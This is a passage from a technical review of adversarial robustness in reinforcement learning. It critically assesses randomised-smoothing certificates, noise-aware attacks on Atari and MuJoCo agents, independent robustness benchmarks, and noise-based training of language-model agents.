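Sun and colleagues applied CROP's formula with 100 copies and got a radius of zero for the smoothed DQN and RADIAL agents in all three of their games. CROP's own experiments used 10,000 copies, which makes the allowance for sampling error ten times smaller. The comparison shows that voting works better with few copies, but it doesn't show that CROP's certificates are uninformative with 10,000.

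### From one decision to a whole episode

A certified radius applies to one action, but users care about the return over a whole episode. CROP can bound the return by running many noisy episodes and deriving a statistical lower bound, or by searching through the action changes that a perturbation could cause, which gives a tighter bound.

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) explains why the proof for images doesn't apply to an episode. An attacker on an image classifier chooses the perturbation without knowing the noise, so the noisy inputs still follow a Gaussian with a shifted mean. In an episode, the agent's first action reveals something about the noise in its first observation. If that noise has caused a mistake, the attacker can leave the second observation alone and save its perturbation budget. The second perturbation then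 depends on the first noise draw, so the two noisy observations together no longer follow a shifted Gaussian.

Their proof gets round this in two steps. For any attacker that acts randomly, there is a deterministic one that does at least as much harm. And in the worst possible environment, no deterministic attacker does better than one that spends its whole budget on the first observation, which reduces the episode to a single shifted Gaussian. If the smoothed agent succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks it, then under attack

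probability of success ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where B is the total size of the perturbations over the episode. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is sure to succeed at least 61% of the time when B equals σ, and 24% when B is twice σ. Success can mean any yes-or-no outcome, such as winning a point or passing a given return, and combining the bounds for every possible return gives a bound on the expected return. Some actions may change under attack without spoiling the guarantee, like a wrong move in Pong while the ball is far away.

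Kumar and colleagues tested this on CartPole, Mountain Car, Freeway and a version of Pong that ends after one point. In CartPole and one-point Pong, the guaranteed return of the smoothed agents exceeded the measured return of undefended agents under attack. The guarantee was useless in a full 21-point game of Pong, because the proof has to allow for environments in which one early perturbation ruins every later reward, even though Pong more or less starts over after each point.

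### Smoothing an agent that never trained with noise

Sun and colleagues measured how smoothing affects agents that others had designed to run without it. The table shows clean returns. The last column averages the three games after rescaling each so that total failure scores 0 and the ordinary DQN scores 1.

| Agent | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 | 34.0 | 48,320 | 1.000 |
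| DQN, smoothed only at test time | −20.8 | 22.2 | 29,640 | 0.424 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 32.6 | 39,620 | 0.926 |
| RADIAL-DQN, smoothed only at test time | −21.0 | 22.2 | 13,420 | 0.310 |
| S-DQN | 20.4 | 34.0 | 47,480 | 0.989 |

Smoothing at test time reduced the ordinary DQN's normalised score by more than half, and in Pong the agent went from playing perfectly to losing nearly every point. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 in Pong and Freeway and 0.05 in RoadRunner. Kos and Song had already found that random noise of 0.05 per pixel badly harmed a Pong agent's performance. Voting doesn't correct this if the noise misleads the network in the same way on most of the noisy copies.

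Robust regularisation didn't help either, as agents trained with RADIAL, SA-Reg and WocaR all scored lower after smoothing than the smoothed DQN. Those methods usually prepare an Atari agent for changes of 1/255, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 25 times larger.

The Freeway scores look suspicious because all four smoothed agents scored 22.2, with the same standard deviation of 2.2. This suggests that they were all following the same fixed behaviour, probably walking forward whatever was on the screen. Three of the four kept roughly that score under every attack, and their average robust returns at b = 0.05, between 0.22 and 0.24, come almost entirely from this game.

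The table shows how much smoothing hurts an agent trained without noise. Sun and colleagues describe the earlier methods as adding noise only at test time, but Kumar and colleagues, who invented policy smoothing, also added it during training. These results therefore don't measure policy smoothing as its inventors used it.

### The denoiser in S-DQN

S-DQN puts a second network, the denoiser, between the noisy observation and the Q-network. Sun and colleagues start from a trained Q-network, keep it fixed and train only the denoiser, for 300,000 frames. The agent collects experience by acting on denoised versions of noisy screens, with some epsilon-greedy exploration. The replay memory stores the clean screens, and the algorithm adds fresh noise whenever it draws one for training. The denoiser then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

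- the average squared difference between the denoised screen and the clean one
- the gap between r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) and Q(denoised s, a)

The first error weights all pixels equally, although the ball in Pong covers only a few of them. The second gives more weight to pixels that affect the Q-values. Its target comes from the clean next screen and the fixed Q-network, so it doesn't change with the noise or over the course of training. For a well-trained Q-network, this target is on average close to the value the network already gives the clean screen, so the denoiser mostly learns to make the original agent behave as though the noise weren't there.

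S-DQN's score of 0.989 is therefore good evidence that an agent can act well on noisy observations but, as with RADIAL-DQN's fine-tuning, weak evidence about learning from scratch. The extra 300,000 frames are few compared with the 6 million steps Zhang and colleagues used to train their DQN, but this doesn't show how many steps an agent would need if the noise were there from the beginning.

Training with noise might take many more frames without a denoiser. In an ablation that removed the denoiser, S-DQN scored −21 in Pong, 0 in Freeway and 960 in RoadRunner after 300,000 frames of training. Kumar and colleagues also trained DQN agents with noise and no denoiser, but for 10 million steps, and those agents learned one-point Pong well enough to get useful guarantees. The ablation may therefore have failed mainly because the training was too short, though differences in the noise level could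 also explain it.

Kumar and colleagues also plotted learning curves at several noise levels, but they did not compare learning speed numerically. They saved the best checkpoint from each run. Training on Freeway was so unstable that they trained five agents at each noise level and kept the best. Selecting the best checkpoint and the best run can hide a loss of reliability.

### How much noise S-DQN can take

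The noise level controls the trade-off between clean and robust return. Each cell below gives S-DQN's clean return, followed by its return at b = 0.03 under S-PGD, a version of PGD that accounts for the noise.

| σ | Pong | Freeway | RoadRunner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 21.0 / −20.8 | 34.0 / 0.0 | 45,180 / 0 |
| 0.05 | 21.0 / 18.6 | 33.6 / 6.8 | 47,480 / 0 |
| 0.10 | 20.4 / 20.2 | 34.0 / 28.0 | 39,200 / 620 |
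| 0.15 | 18.8 / 17.6 | 26.4 / 25.2 | 16,860 / 4,680 |

In Pong and Freeway, a σ of 0.1 gives most of the available robustness with almost no loss of clean return. RoadRunner has no such setting, and the only agent with much robust return at this budget loses nearly two thirds of its clean return. Sun and colleagues chose σ = 0.05 for RoadRunner and 0.1 for the other two games. On their normalised scale, a σ of 0.1 in all three games would give an average clean score of 0.93, and a σ of 0.15 would give 0.69. The headline figure of 0.989 therefore depends on using less noise in RoadRunner, where noise reduces clean return the most.

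Smoothing works better when applied to a robust agent. With a fixed Q-network from RADIAL, S-DQN averaged 0.929 without an attack and 0.735 under S-PGD at b = 0.05. RADIAL without smoothing averaged 0.926 and 0.210, so the added noise and denoiser greatly improved robustness without reducing clean return.

The evidence covers three games, and each score under attack is an average over only five episodes. In RoadRunner, S-DQN's clean return had a standard deviation of almost 9,000, so its 840-point difference from the ordinary DQN is not evidence that either agent scores higher.

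### Median smoothing in S-PPO

PPO agents tolerate Gaussian noise better, and S-PPO needs no denoiser. For each noisy copy of the observation, the policy network outputs a mean and a spread for every torque. S-PPO takes the medians of the means and of the spreads. During training, it samples its action from the resulting Gaussian, so the usual exploration noise remains. At test time, it uses the median of the means as the action.

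The median is less sensitive to outliers than the average, which matters when there are few copies. If five copies give torques of 0.50, 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 and −1.00, the average is 0.20 but the median is 0.50.

Smoothing can bound how much a perturbation changes the action, but it can't guarantee that the action stays exactly the same, because torques vary continuously. With σ = 0.2, a perturbation of total size 0.1 can move each torque no further than the 31st or 69th percentile of the torques that the network outputs on noisy copies of the true observation.

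Sun and colleagues report results for the agent with median performance from 15 training runs on Walker2d and Hopper. They also report results for three more tasks. Robust return in the table is the lowest return across four attacks, two of which train an adversary.

| Task | PPO: clean / robust | PPO smoothed at test time | S-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 4,301 / 275 | 3,582 / 401 | 4,552 / 944 |
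| Hopper | 3,321 / 695 | 3,211 / 707 | 3,583 / 995 |
| Humanoid | 4,913 / 153 | 4,875 / 153 | 6,956 / 265 |
| Ant | 6,141 / −1,817 | 6,106 / −1,817 | 5,654 / 474 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,371 / −489 | 5,272 / −490 | 5,140 / 2,648 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, smoothing at test time lowered PPO's average normalised clean return from 0.870 to 0.783, a much smaller drop than for DQN, and training with smoothing raised it to 0.929. The best score in each task is set to 1, so PPO's 0.870 does not indicate a loss. S-PPO's clean return was 42% above PPO's on Humanoid, but 8% below it on Ant and 4% below it on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah loss is much smaller than the 25% by which SA-Reg reduced PPO's return in Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments. However, the base agents and training settings differ, and S-PPO's robust return on HalfCheetah is well below its clean return.

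These scores are better evidence about learning than S-DQN's, because S-PPO collects its training data with the smoothed policy. S-PPO trained for 2 million steps on Walker2d and Hopper, as Zhang and colleagues did, and reached a slightly higher clean return than PPO. Any slowdown was therefore too small or too short to lower the final score. Sun and colleagues don't show learning curves, so their results don't rule out slower learning at first.

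S-PPO alone isn't very robust on most of these tasks. Adding SA-Reg raised its robust return on Walker2d to 4,026, with a clean return of 4,566, without a trade-off between the two. On Hopper, adding smoothing to WocaR lowered clean return from 3,652 to 2,335 and also slightly lowered robust return.

Most of the clean return of both smoothed agents seems to come from training rather than pooling. With only one noisy copy, and so nothing to pool, S-DQN still scored 18.2 in Pong, compared with 21.0 with 100 copies. On Walker2d, S-PPO returned 4,654 with one copy and 4,552 with 100. Each decision in Pong took 0.115 seconds with 100 copies, 27 times as long as with one.

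### Attacks that allow for the noise

An ordinary PGD attack computes its gradient at the observation without noise, which a smoothed agent never uses. The perturbation may work on that observation but fail on the noisy copies used in the agent's vote. S-PGD draws fresh noise before every gradient step, so the perturbation has to lower the preferred action's probability under many draws. Sun and colleagues made the same change to PA-AD, an attack with the same kind of adversary as PA-ATLA. The table shows S-DQN's return with b = 0.05.

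| Game | No attack | PGD | S-PGD | PA-AD | S-PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average loss | | 23.6% | 61.8% | 48.1% | 55.4% |

Ordinary PGD removed 23.6% of the return on average, and S-PGD removed 61.8%. Nearly all of this difference comes from Freeway and RoadRunner, since neither attack did much harm in Pong. In Freeway, testing S-DQN only with ordinary PGD would suggest that the attack barely matters, but S-PGD cuts the score well below the 22 that the collapsed agents earned.

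CROP tested its smoothed DQN agents with ordinary PGD, so its measured robust returns may be too high. The same doubt applies to Behzadan and Munir's tests of NoisyNet, though neither result is necessarily wrong.

Attacks that account for the noise aren't always stronger. Sun and colleagues found no clear difference for S-PPO, and on Walker2d the noise-aware versions were slightly weaker. Even for S-DQN, ordinary PA-AD removed 48.1%, so much of the improvement over PGD came from using a different kind of attack.

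Kumar and colleagues tried an attack that averaged over 128 noise draws, but it failed against their agents. They couldn't tell whether the agents were more robust than guaranteed or the attack was weak. One difficulty is that the agent acts on a single noisy copy of its observation at each step. An attacker can make a bad action look best on average and still fail, because the agent may choose another action under the particular noise it draws.

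### How far the guarantees reach

A guarantee holds against every attack within its limits, even ones better than those tested, but the limits here are narrow. Sun and colleagues certify S-DQN's return only for perturbations with a total size of up to 0.005 per frame. Their attacks with b = 0.05 can move an 84 × 84 frame 840 times as far.

Some of the certified returns were also computed from too few episodes. Sun and colleagues allow 2,500 steps in RoadRunner, so a perturbation of 0.005 per step adds up to B = 0.005 × √2,500 = 0.25, which is five times σ. By the formula for whole episodes, a bound on the median return then depends on the return that only about one noisy episode in 3.5 million falls below, but they sampled 1,000 episodes. Their bounds for perturbations of 0.004 and 0.005 are nearly the same (18,067 and 18,001), probably because both are close to the return of the worst episode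 in the sample.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, tried to raise the guaranteed return by training more cautious agents. Their agents maximise

(1/β) · log[ expected value of exp(β × return) ]

with β below zero, which penalises variation in the return. If an agent earns 1 in nine episodes out of ten and 0 in the tenth, its average return is 0.9, but this objective gives 0.86 at β = −0.7. The more negative β is, the more the bad episode counts.

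They smoothed the agents and computed guarantees for Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing), CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem. Cautious agents generally had higher guaranteed returns than agents trained to maximize average return, especially against large perturbations. In Lunar Lander, the guarantee improved as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8. They calculated the guarantees assuming that the attacker perturbs only the first observation, as in the worst case that Kumar and colleagues derived.

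In the maintenance problem, some caution helps, but too much does not. A machine's wear ranges from 0 to 10, and maintenance costs 2, or 5 once the machine has reached the last stage. The best policy is to repair the machine when its wear passes a threshold, and cautious training lowers that threshold. Suppose the true wear is 8 and an attacker makes it look like 6. An agent that repairs from level 7 will wait and may later need the maintenance that costs 5, while one that repairs from level 4 will still repair the machine now. The second agent also makes more repairs when there is no attack, and if the threshold is too low, the extra repairs cost more than the protection saves. The comparison covers guaranteed returns but not clean returns, so it doesn't measure how much this caution lowers returns without an attack.

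## Independent benchmarks and re-tests of robust agents

Most of the scores so far come from researchers testing their own defences on tasks, attacks and baselines they chose. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers often test robust agents in one-off environments that may suit the proposed algorithm unusually well. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) also criticise inconsistent evaluation and poor reproducibility.

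### How a table of scores can mislead

Tuning alone can make a defence appear to improve clean return. Suppose a defence has no effect on clean return, and its inventors train one agent with each of six settings and report the best. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 500, the best of the six will average about 630 points above the mean. An undefended baseline trained once doesn't get this advantage. Selection can also exaggerate the loss of clean return, as when Andam and colleagues favoured the most robust agents. So readers can't correct a published table by assuming that it always understates the loss.

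With few training runs, random variation between runs can be as large as the effect. If the standard deviation across runs is 1,000 and each method has three runs, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of about 800. Robust return also depends on which attack is used, as S-DQN's scores in Freeway showed.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original ATLA experiments trained plain PPO for 976 rounds of 2,048 steps, about 2 million steps in all, and ATLA for 2,441 rounds, about 5 million steps. Even if the two agents had the same clean return, ATLA might have needed two and a half times as much training to reach it.

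### RobustRLlib: average gains in altered environments

RobustRLlib provides 17 robust and six standard algorithms through one programming interface. Chen and colleagues tested them in 273 altered settings, such as stronger gravity, weaker motors or delayed actions. The main comparison covers 14 robust and six standard algorithms in 220 of these settings, with five training runs per method. Some algorithms are offline, so they learn from a fixed set of recorded data and never explore. For nearly every method, Chen and colleagues tested the final agent instead of the best checkpoint.

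Scores run from 0 for a reference such as random play to 100 for a strong agent. The table gives each group's average gain, with 95% intervals for the gain over the algorithm each method builds on.

| Group | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over the average standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, altered learning (two versions of ATLA, and RSC) | +5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | +9.5 |
| Online, altered environment (RARL, domain randomisation) | +6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | +9.6 |
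| Offline, altered learning | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | +2.9 |
| Offline, altered data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | +7.6 |
| Offline, learned generative model | +2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | +9.8 |

RSC rewrites stored experience to remove accidental correlations, and domain randomisation varies the physics between training episodes. The middle column better measures what robustness adds, although it leaves out methods without a matching base algorithm. For altered data, the middle figure comes from a single method, which gained nothing over its base algorithm, while the group as a whole beat the average standard algorithm by 7.6 points.

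Robust methods had higher average scores than non-robust methods at every level of change. Both groups' scores fell markedly as the changes grew, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1 at the most severe. Scores fell further when several changes were combined. ATLA-SA, which adds the SA regulariser and a memory to ATLA, was the strongest online method, but it kept less than half of its normal score under combined changes.

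These gains don't measure clean return, because all 220 settings differ from the normal task. The mildest level comes closest, since it changes gravity, body or motor strength by only 10% in the three locomotion tasks. A large average loss of clean return would probably have reduced the robust methods' lead there. But that lead is averaged over methods with different base algorithms, and the average can hide a loss in any one of them. The domain-randomised SAC agent also trained on variations of up to 10% in these three quantities, so the mildest level was not new to it.

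### Training steps in RobustRLlib

Chen and colleagues trained SAC and most methods based on it for 1 million steps, and PPO for 2 million. They kept ATLA's original budget of about 5 million agent steps, so two of the three methods behind the +5.5 in the table had 2.5 times as many steps as PPO, their baseline. Chen and colleagues justify PPO's budget by showing that it still improved between 1 million and 2 million steps. PPO might have improved further with 5 million, so some of ATLA's gain may come from longer training. ATLA alternates between training the agent and training an adversary, and if the 5 million doesn't include the adversary's steps, it used about 10 million in total.

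They handled this better in their experiments on a simulated humanoid robot, where PPO trained for 1,500 rounds and ATLA's agent and adversary split the same total, with 750 each.

RARL's settings are weak evidence that its adversary may hinder exploration. In the three locomotion tasks, the adversary acts from the first step. In PointMaze, where the agent has to find a goal in a maze, the adversary waits for 50,000 steps and then applies no force with probability 0.25. In CarRacing, the TRPO version of RARL waits for 300,000 steps, applies no force with probability 0.5, and gives the agent five turns for each of the adversary's. The PPO version gets a small entropy bonus in CarRacing and in a robot-arm task, while plain PPO gets none. Chen and colleagues don't explain these choices. The choices are consistent with a full-strength adversary having stopped the agent from learning, but confirming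 this would take an experiment with and without the delay.

### Does a defence help where its inventors intended?

Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method was designed to resist doesn't reliably predict where it helps. They base this on tests of online and offline methods in the same 22 Hopper settings. Among the online methods, domain-randomised SAC did best against changed dynamics and delays, and ATLA-SA did best against altered observations and actions.

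The online results only partly fit the conclusion. Domain randomisation targets dynamics and ATLA-SA targets observations, and each came first on its own target. Surprisingly, they also led on actions and delays, which no online method in the library targets. ATLA-SA's lead on observations may be partly due to a weakened attack, because the attack in these tests requires a network without memory and ATLA-SA's network has memory.

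Return also does not always show whether an agent behaves safely. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, an agent trained with domain randomisation and one trained with SPiDR, a method that also limits unsafe behaviour, both succeeded about 99.6% of the time. The SPiDR agent stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, while the other agent never did.

### RRLS: slower learning on Walker

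In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared robust methods built on TD3, a successor to DDPG that trains two Q-functions to avoid overestimating returns. They trained each method ten times, for 5 million steps per run, then varied friction and the masses of body parts over a wide grid.

The table gives each method's score in the worst setting, then its average over the grid. Plain TD3, which has no defence, scores 0 on this scale, so a negative score means a method did worse than plain TD3. M2TD3, whose adversary chooses the physical parameters with the lowest estimated value, scores 1. NR-MDP is the version of Tessler and colleagues' method that blends the agent's action with an adversary's.

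| Task | Domain randomisation | RARL | NR-MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.06 / 1.65 | 0.44 / 0.69 | −0.25 / 0.44 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.07 / 2.31 | 0.13 / −1.30 | −0.10 / −0.58 |
| Hopper | 0.86 / 2.08 | 0.50 / −0.99 | −0.31 / −0.85 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.04 / 1.15 | 0.44 / 0.47 | −2.22 / −0.83 |
| Walker | 0.57 / 1.22 | 0.12 / −0.35 | −0.04 / −1.08 |

RARL improved the worst case in all five tasks but lowered the average in three. Zouitine and colleagues write that it beat TD3's average only in HumanoidStandup, but this doesn't match their score for Ant. NR-MDP did worse than plain TD3 in nine of the ten comparisons, though some of these differences are much smaller than the variation between runs. Its adversary disturbs actions, so the agent never trained for changed masses or friction. M2TD3 and domain randomisation trained on the kinds of change used in the test, and both beat TD3's average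 in every task.

These averages aren't clean returns either. For example, Hopper's normal torso mass is 3.53, but the grid runs only from 0.1 to 3.0, so it excludes the normal task.

The learning curves for Walker are more informative about sample efficiency. TD3 and domain randomisation improved steeply at first, while the two methods with a learned adversary, RARL and M2TD3, started more slowly. RARL's return levelled off only near the end of the 5 million steps, but M2TD3 finished with the highest return of the four. These curves are the clearest sign in any of these benchmarks that adversarial training slows learning, and they suggest that a learned adversary slows it more than random variation does.

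Caution is warranted because the curves varied a lot between runs. Also, if Zouitine and colleagues measured return while the adversary was acting, a low curve would partly reflect the attack rather than slow learning. This could matter a great deal in HalfCheetah, where RARL's fully trained agent averaged −74 against its own adversary.

### Robust-Gymnasium: noise during training and testing

Gu and colleagues built Robust-Gymnasium, a benchmark with more than 60 tasks that lets users disturb observations, rewards, actions or the environment. In one experiment, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a trained PPO agent's observations in HalfCheetah, and its return fell from 5,751 to 901. The same amount of noise on its actions lowered the return only to 3,790.

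PPO did better under noise when it was also trained with noise. The learning curves from that training cover 3 million steps, but they show return with the noise on. A lower curve may mean that the agent learned more slowly, or that the task is harder when observations are unreliable. Telling these apart would require measuring return without noise at regular intervals during training.

The curves for RSC have the same limitation. RSC learned more steadily than ATLA and another robust method in two robot-arm tasks where objects changed position or colour. But it generates extra data as it learns, and Gu and colleagues note that its training efficiency may need improvement.

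In one case, PCRPO, an algorithm that limits unsafe behaviour, earned a higher return on a walking task with disturbances than without them. The disturbances were present during both training and testing, so an easier test can't explain the gain. Gu and colleagues suggest that suitable disturbances during training may improve performance, which would agree with the results on Ant. They didn't test whether the gain came from better exploration.

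### Korkmaz's tests on Atari images

An Atari agent that withstands small perturbations may still fail when the picture changes in other ways. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) examined this possibility by comparing DDQN, a variant of DQN, with a version trained using the SA regulariser.

Korkmaz searched for the smallest perturbation that would change each agent's preferred action, keeping every pixel change below 1/255. She then split the perturbations into spatial frequencies. Low-frequency patterns change gradually across the screen rather than sharply from pixel to pixel. In RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, the perturbations that worked on the defended agents were more concentrated at low frequencies.

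She concludes that defended agents may be more sensitive to low-frequency changes, but her measurement doesn't establish this. If true, it would support the claim that ordinarily trained agents can be more robust to natural changes, since differences in lighting are mostly low-frequency. But suppose an ordinary agent changes its action after a high-frequency perturbation of size 1 or a low-frequency one of size 3, while a defended agent needs a high-frequency perturbation of size 8 or a low-frequency one of size 4. The smallest effective perturbation is then high-frequency for the ordinary agent and low-frequency for the defended one, even though the defended agent tolerates larger perturbations of both kinds.

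In a second test, Korkmaz blackened one pixel at a time and recorded how much value any resulting change of action would lose, by the agent's own estimate. She summarised each map of losses with a ratio whose square is roughly the number of pixels that matter. The table gives that number, out of 7,056 pixels.

| Game | DDQN | With SA regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 2,887 | 419 |
| BankHeist | 1,475 | 24 |
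| RoadRunner | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 2,480 | 4 |

The defended agents' sensitivity was concentrated in far fewer pixels, which could be an improvement if those were the pixels that matter for play. In Freeway they formed a regular grid, whereas the ordinary agent's sensitive pixels lay where it crosses the road. In RoadRunner, however, the ordinary agent reacted to a part of the screen it can never enter. These maps fit Korkmaz's broader point, that the defence removes some weaknesses and creates others, better than a claim that ordinary training is safer.

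Korkmaz also reports that her attack overcame the certified defence within its stated limit. A valid certificate rules out such an attack for every observation it covers, so the attack must have succeeded on observations without one. Zhang and colleagues' Freeway agent had a guarantee at this limit, but Korkmaz's agents may have had weaker guarantees. An attack can also change an action without lowering the return by much.

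A direct test would apply the same change in brightness or blur to agents with and without a defence and compare their returns. Chen and colleagues applied such changes to only one agent, an undefended robot controller that had learned from demonstrations. Strong blur cut its performance to a third, while brightening changed the images about seven times as much and did almost no harm. The size of a change in the pixels is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does, but this test can't show whether a defence helps or hurts.

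### Undefended algorithms under attack

If exploration noise made agents robust, ordinary algorithms that explore differently might also differ in robustness. In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) attacked PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC agents trained without a defence. They tested the agents on five MuJoCo tasks, with six random seeds and 100 episodes per seed.

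TD3 and SAC lost the smallest share of their return under simple noise that used no knowledge of the network, and DDPG lost the largest. The ranking changed under attacks that used the network's gradients. DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive when the attacker altered observations, and SAC lost a lot of return under even small attacks on its actions.

Liu and colleagues rank TD3 as the most robust overall, but an odd result on Ant may have inflated its position. Small attacks on TD3's actions raised its average return by almost 100%, an effect that disappeared when they left out Ant. Such a large gain suggests that the agent hadn't learned Ant well before the attack.

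They suggest that SAC's entropy bonus and the noise TD3 adds to actions in its learning target may work like mild adversarial training. They also point out that both algorithms use two Q-functions, but they tested neither explanation. The comparison of TD3 with DDPG gives little support to an explanation based on exploration, because both explore by adding noise to a deterministic policy's actions and differ mainly in the learning update.

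### Learning curves and exploration

None of these benchmarks measures exploration. They score agents by return or, in some robot tasks, by success, survival and safety, and don't compare how many different states defended and undefended agents visit. RobustRLlib's PointMaze task comes closest, since the agent has to find a goal. But a random agent reaches 0.23 goals per 300 steps, or about one every 1,300 steps, so a defence could weaken exploration considerably and the agent would still find the reward early in training, unlike in Montezuma's Revenge.

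All three benchmark suites include learning curves. Robust-Gymnasium uses them for most of its comparisons, while RobustRLlib and RRLS use final scores for their main comparisons. But none compares how many steps defended and undefended agents need to reach the same clean return. Gu and colleagues list better sample efficiency in robust settings as future work.

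## Experiments with noise in the reinforcement learning of language models

The Atari and robot benchmarks don't measure exploration, but some experiments on language models do. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. After training it to imitate existing text, developers often continue with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to each prompt, and a checker gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the better answers more probable.

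GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm for this, is a variant of PPO. It scores each answer by

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 3 of 12 answers are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If all 12 are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

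Exploration here means variety among the sampled answers. Researchers often measure it by the entropy of the next-token distribution, and increase it by raising the temperature, which flattens that distribution. If a model solves a problem with probability 0.5, more than 99.9% of its groups of 12 sampled answers will contain both right and wrong ones. If the probability is 0.01, only about 11% will. A model that settles early on one mistaken approach therefore gets little information that could correct it. Entropy is an imperfect measure of this danger because, as Jerge, Pelczar and Downes (2026) point out in *Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels*, answers can differ in wording and still cluster around the same wrong idea.

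### Random noise inside an agent

In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents to withstand changes to the model itself. Developers make such changes when they compress a model to run it more cheaply, by deleting parts of it or rounding its weights. Deleting the least important 20% of the channels (intermediate values) in an ordinary agent's feed-forward layers cut its success rate on a shopping task from 57% to 2%.

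Their method, SPrPO, multiplies each channel by 1 plus a random number with mean zero. It keeps the same random numbers while the agent collects a batch of episodes and learns from it, much as Igl and colleagues did with dropout. The standard deviation for each channel is

ρ × estimated improvement / channel's sensitivity

where ρ sets the overall amount of noise. Sensitivity is the size of the gradient of the training objective with respect to that channel's noise. A channel with four times the sensitivity gets a quarter of the noise, so both channels disturb the objective about equally. The method estimates improvement from the squared size of the policy gradient, which allows more noise when training is making progress.

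A theorem motivates this rule. An update improves the perturbed agent with probability at least 1 − β if the expected improvement is at least √((1 − β)/β) times its standard deviation across perturbations. For a probability of 90%, the threshold is three standard deviations. SPrPO makes this condition easier to meet but does not check whether it holds. The accompanying definition of robustness is also weak. It compares the return under one perturbation with the average return under perturbation, so an agent that fails under every perturbation satisfies it.

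Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1.5 billion weights, for 200 steps of 128 episodes each. In WebShop, the agent has 15 actions to find and buy a product that fits a description. In ALFWorld, it has 50 actions to complete a household task described in text. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. SAM is an adversarial baseline that perturbs the channels in the direction that most harms the training objective.

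| Task and training | No perturbation | Random noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 20% of channels deleted | 6-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, ordinary | 57.0 | 18.7 | 2.3 | 45.2 |
| WebShop, equal noise in all channels | 50.6 | 17.9 | 0.3 | 39.8 |
| WebShop, SAM | 52.3 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 34.9 |
| WebShop, SPrPO | 60.0 | 30.1 | 12.4 | 55.7 |
| ALFWorld, ordinary | 87.6 | 65.0 | 41.7 | 87.0 |
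| ALFWorld, equal noise in all channels | 89.1 | 72.3 | 23.7 | 87.5 |
| ALFWorld, SAM | 86.9 | 66.8 | 22.0 | 86.3 |
| ALFWorld, SPrPO | 91.9 | 75.9 | 47.1 | 91.2 |

SPrPO improved robustness without lowering the clean success rate. Its clean gain on ALFWorld is large compared with the variation between runs, but its gain on WebShop is only about 1.2 standard errors.

An ablation on WebShop suggests why equal noise did worse. With ρ at 0.2 but no allowance for sensitivity, the success rate was 48.8% in the clean setting and 27.1% under random noise. Compared with ordinary training, this traded clean success for robustness to noise. Allowing for sensitivity raised the rates to 60.0% and 30.1%. Much of the loss in clean success therefore came from putting too much noise in the wrong channels.

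The result depends on careful tuning. At ρ = 0.1 the agent was no more robust than an ordinary one, and at ρ = 0.3 its clean success rate fell to 48.3%. The main result comes from the best of six combinations of settings, so it probably overstates the agent's performance a little. The agent's advantage over ordinary training also disappeared when Wang and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits. Dropout made training collapse, as did noise applied directly to the weights.

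Small disturbances can ruin an episode because the agent has to choose valid actions in the right order. In one WebShop episode with 6-bit weights, the SPrPO agent bought a suitable product, while the ordinary agent found the product but then clicked the same size 12 times in a row until it ran out of actions.

SPrPO needs no extra episodes, but each training step took 67% longer on ALFWorld and 78% longer on WebShop. Wang and colleagues measured robustness at test time, but they didn't measure the diversity of the agents' behaviour or how many steps each method needed to reach a given success rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the noise improved exploration or sped up learning.

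### Distorted images in half of the answers

*NoisyRollout* (Liu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) used noise mainly for exploration. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which reads images as well as text, on 2,100 geometry problems with diagrams. For each problem, the model wrote six answers from the original diagram and six from a copy with added Gaussian noise. All 12 formed one group, but the update treated every answer as a response to the original diagram.

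Liu and colleagues' method combines noisy data with a clean update, which neither Igl and colleagues' experiments nor the VALT experiments did. Liu and colleagues also tried updating on whichever image the model had seen. This did not meaningfully improve on ordinary GRPO, although they had limited resources for tuning it.

The baseline was GRPO with 12 answers from the original diagram. Averaged over four random seeds for the training data, NoisyRollout raised accuracy on unseen geometry problems from 51.7% to 54.2%, and average accuracy on five other benchmarks from 57.2% to 58.8%. It beat the baseline on both measures with every seed.

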